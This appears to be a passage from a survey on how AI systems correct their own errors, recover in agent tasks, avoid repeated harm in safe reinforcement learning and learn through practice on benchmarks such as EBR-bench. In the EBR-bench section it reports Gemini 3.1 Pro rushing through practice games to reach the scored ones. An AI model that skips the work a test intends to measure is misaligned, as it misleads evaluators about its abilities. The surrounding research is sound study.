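A language model can also review its own answer and change it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. They compared this with a version in which the answer key stopped the process as soon as the model was right:

| Model and questions | First answer | After one self-review | With the answer key |
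|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 85.5% |

Accuracy rose only with the answer key. The key prevents the model from abandoning a right answer, but it also allows guessing to raise accuracy. Each common-sense question has five options, so after a wrong answer, two different random guesses among the remaining four would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors. That would raise its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

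Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. A published self-correction method had improved results on a writing task with set requirements, but only the later prompts stated those requirements fully. When the researchers included the full requirements in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

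Results for newer models are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, school maths and causal inference. Revising answers without outside feedback lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task: 20 of 28 for reading comprehension, but only 10 of 28 for maths and 9 of 26 for causal inference.

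Zhang separates the two effects of a revision. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that it fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

Results from two Llama models show why starting accuracy matters. In maths, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. In reading comprehension, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers but changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Yet the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points and the large model's fell by 1.1, because the small model had started at 17.4% accuracy and the large one at 89.3%. A model that starts at 90% accuracy must correct wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones to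 keep its accuracy from falling.

An initial accuracy of 17.4% is also very low for school maths. The second pass may have helped partly because it gave the model another chance to work through the problem, much as the better prompt did in the 2023 writing task.

The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models five versions of the instruction to reconsider, and average accuracy in reading comprehension fell with all five. The neutral wording lowered accuracy the least, while pressing the models to change their answers introduced more errors than it corrected.

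Confidence could help select which answers to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to select them using the first answer and its confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B in reading comprehension, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B in causal inference, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and selective revision produced none of this gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records do not establish that every classifier was tested on data independent of its training.

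The errors that stronger models make may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. A low correction rate therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is worse at checking, since it may have avoided the easy mistakes.

### Errors in the model's own words

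A model that leaves an error alone may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may have the knowledge and fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by planting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained the error. In the other, it appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The measure is

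blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's / accuracy when the error is the user's)

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's success rate falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the knowledge needed to correct the error.

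Tsui traces the problem to training data. Typical instruction-training sets contain almost no examples of a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it, while data generated by reasoning models contain many. Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Training on such examples may be one reason newer reasoning models correct themselves more often.

The findings on planted errors may not carry over fully to natural ones. When Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Because every planted item contained an error, the "Wait" result does not show how many correct answers the same prompt would lead models to change to wrong ones.

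### Finding the cause of a failed step

Agents usually have more evidence of a mistake than a model rereading its own answer does. For example, a tool may return an error message, or a web page may fail to change. To recover, the agent has to notice the error, find the step where it occurred, work out the cause and change its plan.

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested these abilities in agents that run several tools at once. Each of its 10,626 cases has a partly completed plan, the latest tool results and one or more errors. The 14 types of error include a missing parameter, a wrong dependency between two steps and an unnecessary tool call. Some errors come from real runs, and the researchers inserted others into correct runs. In first-level cases the error occurred in the latest round, while in second-level cases errors have spread or accumulated over several rounds.

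The agent writes a diagnosis and an updated plan. Another language model scores most of the 15 items in the rubric, which cover the structure of the plan, the diagnosis and the replanning. Its marks exactly matched human marks about 81% of the time. Selected results from the first level, out of 100:

| Model | Plan structure | Diagnosis | Replanning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49.9 | 46.2 | 29.8 | 89.3% |
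| GPT-5.2 | 57.5 | 81.8 | 41.2 | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 55.2 | 94.8% |

GPT-5.2 had the best diagnosis score of the models tested but was well behind Opus 4.6 at replanning. An agent can evidently describe an error well without repairing it efficiently. BenchTrace also scores diagnosis, alongside its staged repeats.

Most of these differences don't show up in completion rates, which ranged from 88.8% to 94.8% across all models and both levels, while no model's average rubric score reached 70. Agents often finished by making redundant calls or taking extra rounds. If the shortest solution takes two rounds and the agent takes five, it scores 2/5, or 0.4, on one rubric item. Low replanning scores therefore partly measure inefficiency rather than failure. The tools were also simulated, so the benchmark would not record damage that extra calls might do on a live booking system.

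Unnecessary calls were the hardest errors to diagnose. The open model DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 69.3 for diagnosing them and 84.3 for diagnosing wrong parameters. An unnecessary call can succeed without the visible failure that a wrong parameter usually produces.

### Starting from someone else's mess

Recovery-Bench tests whether an agent can complete a task after an earlier attempt has failed. The company Letta had GPT-4o mini attempt command-line tasks, then had stronger agents continue the failed runs from the files and commands left behind. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) reports that these agents succeeded 11.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.3% for the same models starting the original tasks from scratch.

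Part of that drop may come from task selection. The recovery test used only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, so they were probably harder than average. A fairer comparison would use clean starts on the same tasks.

The comparison between types of starting information is more convincing. Agents did best when they received only the altered files, worse when they also got a summary of the earlier actions, and worst when they got the full history. This fits Gumaan's finding about recorded failures.

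The order of the models changed too. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third in recovery. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a clean start but ranked first in recovery. The conference abstract *Recovery-Bench* concludes that resilience to a corrupted context is a separate aspect of performance. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only five models on one set of tasks. The test also asks agents to recover from another model's mistakes, which Tsui's results suggest are easier to correct than their own.

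### Recovery during an ordinary run

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied mistakes that agents made and sometimes fixed by themselves. They collected 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents or used several applications. Two language models drafted the error labels, and three researchers checked each one. For every error, they marked when it began, when the agent visibly recognised it and when the problem was gone.

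In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It detected the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. The rate was 54.8% on the main set of computer tasks and 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, although one took 78. In 172 cases the agent recovered without any sign that it had recognised the error. For instance, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages might select the right product and carry on.

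On tasks where all three of the main models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. These results are compatible with the 2023 finding on self-correction, because the agents had the results of their actions to work from, while the 2023 models had only their own reasoning.

Agents often failed a task even after recovering from an error. They completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, about the same as when they recovered from none (20.6%). Agents may both recover and succeed more often on easier tasks, so these figures do not measure how much recovery itself contributed to success.

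Duan and colleagues also tried to predict, at the moment an error occurred, whether the agent would recover without help. Their method identified 59% to 75% of the errors that would remain unresolved, depending on the model. A supervisor who relied on it would miss 25% to 41% of the errors that needed intervention.

They then asked whether recovering from one error helps the agent recover from later ones. They paired each error the agent had fixed with every error that began later in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. The agent recovered from the later error in 56.8% of pairs. The rate was 76.0% when the two errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were not.

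Duan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that recovering from one error helps with similar ones later. That may be true, but the study doesn't compare these errors with similar ones that came after a failed recovery or without any earlier error. Some types of error are easy to fix, and if clicking in the wrong box is one of them, an agent will probably fix it both times without having learned anything. Runs with many errors also count for more, since six errors fixed one after another make 15 pairs and two make only one.

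The evidence on speed has a similar weakness. In same-type pairs where the agent recovered both times, the second recovery took no more steps than the first in 79.4% of cases. That figure includes ties, which are common when a typical recovery takes two steps, so it would be well above half even without learning.

The 200 same-type pairs are also evidence that the agents had not learned to avoid the mistake. In each pair, the agent fixed an error and then made another of the same type before the run ended.

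## Theory and simulation: counting harm while an agent learns

Duan and colleagues recorded agents that made mistakes after they had finished training. An agent that learns by trial and error also makes mistakes during training, and outside a simulator those mistakes can hurt people. In simulation, researchers can count every harm an agent does while it learns, and in simpler mathematical settings they can sometimes prove an upper limit on that harm.

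### Reward, cost and regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its rule for choosing actions, called its policy, may be nearly random at first. Training makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely, so the total reward per episode usually rises. A simulated delivery robot that earns reward for moving towards its destination can learn to drive there without anyone programming a route.

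That robot may also learn to drive through a flower bed, because the reward measures only progress. Researchers can add a separate signal called a cost, such as 1 for every time step the robot spends in the flower bed and 0 for every other step. The cumulative cost is the sum of these costs over an episode. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected cumulative cost ≤ d

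The designer chooses the limit d, and "expected" means averaged over the random differences between episodes.

A limit on cost states the safety requirement directly. A designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against this because nobody knows beforehand how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

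Regret is the gap between how well an agent did while learning and how well a reference policy would have done over the same period. If a careful driver would have damaged the flower bed twice during a training run and the robot damaged it 300 times, the robot's regret is 298, even if it ends up as careful as the driver. A test of the finished policy doesn't count the damage done during training.

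### What a limit of 25 allows

Ray and colleagues at OpenAI built *Safety Gym* (2019), a benchmark for comparing how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while learning. Three simulated robots (a simple one that slides across a plane, a small car and a four-legged walker) have to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box. They must avoid danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route.

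Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues limit the cost to 25 per episode. They report the final policy's reward, its cumulative cost, and the cost rate, their measure of regret, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the total number of steps. An agent that averages exactly 25 per episode throughout training has a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025.

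This limit does not require an agent to stop repeating a mistake. Suppose every unsafe step is a separate collision. An agent that has 25 collisions in every episode satisfies the constraint indefinitely. So does an agent that repeatedly has 24 episodes without collisions and then one with 625. Both have a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate doesn't distinguish a steady run from one with large swings.

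A designer could also limit the share of episodes with more than, say, 30 collisions. That would rule out the second agent but not the first.

Some training methods tend to hold an agent near the limit. A Lagrangian method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, raising the weight during training when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. If risky shortcuts increase the reward, an agent whose average of 10 collisions is below the limit will face a shrinking penalty until it takes more risks. In *CRAX*, a newer benchmark, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that three methods, two of them Lagrangian, kept costs close to the limit under most training settings. They count this as reliable safety, which is consistent with the usual definition.

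A limit of zero would rule out repeated harm, because costs are never negative and cannot cancel out. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) uses that limit for Safety Gym's box-pushing tasks. Even with this limit, recording no cost over a finite number of test episodes does not prove that the risk is zero.

### A better report from the same log

A simulator's log contains enough information to measure repetition directly. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard, so a tester could do the following for each kind:

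1. Merge consecutive unsafe steps into one harm, so that ten steps inside a danger zone count once.
2. Count an exposure each time the robot comes within a fixed distance of the hazard, whether or not it touches it.
3. Mark the first training update that uses data from a harm. This is the agent's first lesson.
4. Count the harms before that update, the share of later exposures that end in harm (the repeat rate), and the number of safe exposures before each repeat.

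Agents often train in batches, so they can cause many harms before their first update. Safety Gym's two simpler robots acted for 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, between updates. At 50 unsafe steps per episode, that would be 1,500 unsafe steps before the policy first changed.

Here are three invented robots, each with 30 exposures and 8 harms. Each has its first lesson after the tenth exposure:

| Robot | Harms before the first lesson | Repeat rate afterwards | Safe exposures before each repeat |
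|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| B | 7 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 18 |
| C | 2 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If every harm counts equally and the runs are equally long, all three robots have the same cumulative cost and the same cost rate. Yet A shows no sign of having learned, while B caused harm often at first and then almost stopped. C avoided the hazard 14 times in a row and then hit it the next six times, which suggests that it learned to avoid it and then forgot.

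The report should also give the number of exposures. A robot that learns to keep well away from hazards will have few exposures, so its repeat rate could stay high even as it does less harm.

### Results on Safety Gym and its successors

Ray and colleagues compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions that add a Lagrangian penalty and with CPO, which calculates its penalty afresh at each update. The table gives averages over the 18 environments with safety constraints, as multiples of PPO's results:

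| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian versions cut unsafe steps during training by about three-quarters but gave up at least two-thirds of the reward. On the four-legged robot, they earned almost no reward. An agent that barely moves will rarely hit anything, so the low count of unsafe steps there is weak evidence that it learned to avoid hazards.

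Later benchmarks extended the range of tests. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets experimenters inject the same simulated disturbance repeatedly, which would make it easier to compare an agent's response before and after a lesson. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is now the most widely used benchmark for safe control of simulated robots. *CRAX* runs on graphics processors and simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium at its fastest.

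Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safety methods and plain PPO on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level but earned the highest reward among the safe policies in only two. P3O did so in eight but was safe in only 71%. When the agents had to learn from camera images, neither PPO nor any safety method produced a useful policy on five of the eight tasks.

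Tomilin and colleagues also measure violations during training, but their main comparison uses the finished policy. On a task that counts each unsafe step as 1, a policy passes with an average of 24 per episode, although that adds up to about 3,000 steps in unsafe contact over the 128 episodes. The same limit also allows different behavior on different tasks, because some tasks count more when a foot goes further into a hazard zone or the agent rises higher.

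Their check on statistical reliability also casts some doubt on older results. The 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the average score with three training runs per method, compared with ±22% with five. Ray and colleagues used three runs per environment, although their averages over 18 environments should be more stable than the result for any single environment.

### Agents that forget catastrophes

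Ray and colleagues point out that many standard algorithms discard old experience, so they must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from. They suggest that agents with a memory might do better. But *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already shown that an ordinary memory may not be enough.

Deep Q-networks (DQNs) use a neural network to estimate the total future reward of each possible action, and usually take the action with the highest estimate. A DQN trains on a replay buffer, a store of past experiences. Early in training, the buffer contains many catastrophes, and the network learns to give low values to the actions that cause them. The agent then avoids those actions, so new experiences contain no catastrophes. Once the old ones have dropped out of the buffer, training no longer corrects the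 network's estimates for situations close to a catastrophe, and the agent can drift back to the actions it had learned to avoid.

A larger catastrophe penalty does not help, because the agent trains on the penalty only while the catastrophe is in the buffer. Keeping every experience does not solve the problem either. If 100 falls are mixed with a million other experiences and each update samples 32 at random, only about one update in 300 includes a fall.

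Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate this. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward at each move equals the position, but beyond 1 the player falls off and the episode ends. A simple policy of going right below some threshold and left above it works well. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with more training it began always going right and kept falling off the hill.

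The DQN also failed at Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A perfect policy would never drop the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

The remedy, which Lipton and colleagues call intrinsic fear, is a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few moves. That number of moves is the fear radius. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm puts the states just before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The second network trains on equal numbers of examples from each, so catastrophes make up half of its lessons however rare they become. The DQN then learns from this target:

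target = reward + value of the best next action − λ × estimated danger of the next state

In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40. If the second network's danger estimate is 0.5, the penalty is 20, while the reward for a single move is at most 1.

With this penalty, every agent stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs, and the Cart-Pole agents did far better than ordinary DQNs. When Lipton and colleagues instead sampled catastrophes more often from the replay buffer, the agents did no better than the ordinary DQN, so the advance warning seems to matter as well as the memory.

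The warning has to come early enough for the agent to avoid failure. In the first Cart-Pole tests, which used a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the second network signalled danger only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. Later tests used a radius of 20 moves.

Results were less uniform on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agents scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they learned to score, while the ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time allowed. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they scored higher but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agents accepted more deaths in exchange for more points, which is possible when the reward outweighs the penalty. An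 agent can lose a life in Seaquest by colliding with something or running out of oxygen, so the overall rate does not show whether it repeated a particular mistake.

Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the penalty can reduce average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in dangerous states, the loss is at most λε. With λ at 40, that limit is 0.04 if ε is 0.1%, but 0.4 if ε is 1%, so it is useful only when the best policy is almost never in dangerous states. It does not limit the number of catastrophes.

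Someone must label the catastrophes, and the danger buffer stays empty until the first one happens. Intrinsic fear can therefore lower the repeat rate, but it does not reduce the harms before the first lesson. (Language-model agents with stored notes can lose lessons in other ways, which experiments that stage the same mistake again can test.)

### Harms that trial and error cannot teach

An agent that learns from its mistakes may learn too late to avoid irreversible harm. Suppose it must choose between two untried actions, one leading to permanent high reward and the other to permanent disaster. In a second possible world, the outcomes are swapped. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the worlds, so it must choose the same way in both. If it picks the first action with probability p, it meets disaster with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, so its chance of disaster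 is at least 50% in at least one of them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

The argument applies only to agents that have no other source of information. A driving system does not have to hit a pedestrian to learn not to, because engineers can build in a rule or train it in a simulator. But Plaut and colleagues expect sufficiently general agents to meet real-world situations that nobody prepared them for. Ray and colleagues similarly expect simulators to be inadequate where AI systems deal with people.

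Most theoretical guarantees about learning don't limit the total harm an agent does while it learns. Under a typical guarantee, average regret per decision approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but it has made ten times as many mistakes. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, but if any one of the mistakes could be fatal, the total risk has to approach zero.

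Other guarantees assume that every error is reversible, or that the agent starts over after each episode. Some compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, an agent that has already caused a permanent disaster counts as performing perfectly, because no action could improve the outcome.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can avoid trying a dangerous action if someone else already knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses an agent that can ask a mentor before acting. The mentor might be a doctor supervising an AI doctor or a driver ready to take over from an automated car. When asked, the mentor shows what they would do in the current situation.

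The agent's score is its probability of getting through all its decisions without a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities for each decision. Small risks accumulate, so an agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 10,000 decisions has only a 37% chance of avoiding it altogether. Regret here is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

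The central assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, is that advice for one situation remains nearly as safe in a similar one. If x is the present situation and x′ is one where the mentor gave advice, then

|safety of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose the possible situations are divided into 1,000 small sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help an agent choose in the next. Even if each wrong choice adds a catastrophe risk of at most 0.05%, an agent that guesses 100,000 times has less than one chance in 250,000 of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, if the share of decisions on which an agent asks for help shrinks toward zero as the number of decisions grows, the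 agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

They therefore add a second assumption. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn by ordinary means when mistakes are harmless. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. A standard learning method proposes an action, based on the mentor's past answers.
2. The agent finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that same action.
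3. If that situation is not similar enough, the agent asks the mentor and follows the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, to keep improving its proposals.

The learning method limits how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each difference can be. Together they guarantee that the total regret and the share of decisions that need help approach zero as the planned number of decisions grows. Longer runs are safer because the algorithm requires a closer match when the planned number of decisions is larger. The agent therefore asks for help more often in total, but less often per decision.

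The 2025 paper extends the analysis to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with no resets and unlimited possible situations. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path. An agent that lands in "Hell" is therefore still measured against the mentor's path, even if it then acts as well as it can. Similar earlier results by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues assumed a finite number of situations, which an agent could in principle ask about one by one.

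The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2025 bound on the share of decisions that need help shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, a million decisions reduce this factor to 0.03. With ten features they reduce it only to 0.53, and reaching 0.1 would take 10²² decisions. Sepsis scores use dozens of features. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might need much less help, but the proof does not promise it.

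Local generalisation can also fail. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar cancer risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, advice about one would be unsafe for the other. They argue that a better description of the situation would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to detect unfamiliar situations, not the full description. Much of the difficulty then lies in building that detector. For example, two patients' records might be identical except that the second lists a penicillin allergy. A detector that weighs all entries equally would treat the second patient as familiar, and the agent would prescribe penicillin without asking for help.

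The agent is guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application that has no reliably safe mentor. Their model also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A doctor can often answer in time about a prescription, but a backup driver may have less than a second to respond.

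## Repeated-attempt experiments: does practice improve performance?

An agent with no mentor has to learn from its own attempts. Having it repeat a task is the obvious test of this, but its score can rise even if it has learned nothing.

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of a game, scoring 6 in the first and 10 in the last. It may have been lucky in the last round or spent more computation on it, or that round may have been easier. If the game was in its training data, the early rounds may only have prompted it to use knowledge it already had.

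The remedy is a matched control, in which the same system does the same scored task under the same conditions, but without the practice or without any memory of it. Then

learning gain = score after practice − score of the same system without that practice

If the control run scores 9, the learning gain is 1, even though the agent's score rose by 4. Prior familiarity and task difficulty affect both runs, so they largely cancel out.

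Luck cancels out only over many runs, and only if both sets of attempts being compared are the same size. For example, an agent that never learns might be equally likely to score 6 or 10 in any game. Its best score in two games would average 9, and its best in ten games would almost always be 10. Comparing the two would show a gain of about one point from luck alone.

### An obscure card game

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tests learning with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* says models probably have not memorised the game because it is obscure, and that it requires little spatial reasoning. Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and has 21 objectives.

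An agent gets the rulebook, a card lookup tool and a map, but has to discover the objectives itself. By default it plays ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its result is the better of the last two. A run is too long for the model's context, so the software repeatedly replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Epoch AI encourages the agent to keep notes so that specific lessons aren't lost in compaction.

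The first results came from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, published on 1 July 2026, which found no improvement by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 over as many as 30 playthroughs. All three completed far fewer than the 20 objectives completed by an expert human. Newer models outscored those from a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores.

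GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept making the same damaging mistake of pursuing objectives without first dealing with the hazards around them. Hazards in the game cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. As a result of this mistake, both models took 2.1 fatigue per round and got fewer than eight rounds a day. An expert takes about 0.6 and gets about 15 rounds, while random play takes 3.5 and gets about five.

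The agents also made poor use of their practice. Players choose a deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used the same deck type, out of 32 broad types, in at least half of its practice playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended four of its practice playthroughs as fast as it could to reach the scored ones.

When Epoch AI gave the agents an experienced player's advice, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Poor notes were therefore part of the problem, but good ones did not bring the agents close to expert play. A later, more explicit guide had a larger effect.

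### The audit and the two-playthrough control

Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch AI, reviewed the first version of EBR-bench on 31 July 2026. It praised the game but thought the set-up held back the learning that the benchmark was supposed to measure. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction and giving them many more playthroughs.

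Epoch AI declined most of this advice, arguing that keeping one's own notes in order is part of the ability it wants to measure. That is reasonable for a test of how models perform with little help, but Epoch AI concedes that the benchmark probably does not show the most a model could learn. It tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them because the extra practice had little effect.

The auditors also wanted runs without notes or compaction, to test whether the notes and compaction carried the lessons forward. Epoch AI judged such runs impractical because models compact several times in a single playthrough. Its second version, released four days before the review, used a different control. A separate agent gets only two playthroughs and has to score as well as it can right away. Epoch AI subtracts that agent's better score from the better of the two scores that follow practice. Both figures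 are the better of two scores, so a lucky game is equally likely to raise either.

At the time of the audit, this learning gain was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two to three. The main finding from July therefore no longer holds for the newest models.

The figure of five may overstate Opus 5.5's usual gain. Epoch AI plans to test each new model in three settings, with five runs in most experiments, but it does not say which setting produced this figure or give a margin of error. If the figure is the largest of several noisy results, luck probably accounts for part of it.

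Attributing gains of this size to practice also requires matched conditions. In August, Epoch AI compared two thresholds for compaction. With the lower threshold, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or about 2.8 of the 21 objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. If the practised agent and its control had used different thresholds, the effect on their scores could have looked like a typical learning gain or hidden one.

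Thirteen people completed the same test through a text interface. People cannot forget what they have learned, so Epoch AI compared the better of their last two scores with the better of their first two. They knew the first two attempts would not count and might have tried less hard on them, although the records of their games show earnest effort from the start. Either way, their learning gains are not directly comparable with the agents'.

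Since September, Epoch AI has analysed learning gains internally and no longer publishes charts of them. The public leaderboard shows only final scores, which combine what a model could do at the start with what it learned.

### The card that GPT-6 Astra exploited

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did far better than earlier models by exploiting one card. The card lets a player bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used it but, unlike the best human player, had not discovered its full potential. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarises the October update, reports a perfect score on more than half of Astra's attempts.

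Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September. It accepts that the strategy is legitimate but wants to measure learning across the whole game, not the discovery of a single trick. It found that the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models.

A drawback of the ban is that finding the card's potential may itself have been an example of learning. A perfect score doesn't show whether it was, because if Astra had also found the trick in a two-playthrough run, its learning gain would have been zero. Since the card makes fatigue matter much less, an agent could also reach 21 objectives while still handling fatigue badly.

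### Turning memory on and off

Agents that act as personal assistants often keep files about their user between sessions. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such memory improves later work. It has 204 short episodes in 26 families, and each episode starts in a fresh session. In one family, a correction in an early session changes the date of a software freeze from 14 June to 16 June. In a later session, the agent must give the date without being told the correction again.

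The agent attempts each later episode twice, once with access to what it saved and once without. The prompt, tools, grading and random seed stay the same. Each attempt gets a score from 0 to 1, and the learning gain is the score with access minus the score without it.

All seven models gained when they ran in Hermes, an open-source agent framework. The gains ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4, whose average rose from 0.51 to 0.75. Xue and colleagues then kept MiniMax-M2.7 and changed the framework around it:

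| Framework | Recalling facts | Reusing procedures | Consulting stored evidence | Replacing old information | Overall gain | Mechanism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.13 | 0.64 |
| nanobot | +0.06 | −0.06 | +0.13 | +0.37 | +0.13 | 0.57 |
| ZeroClaw | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.08 | +0.15 | +0.12 | 0.55 |
| Agent-Zero | −0.27 | +0.11 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.39 |

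Hermes and nanobot have the same overall gain but improved at different things. With Agent-Zero, the model did worse when it had its memory.

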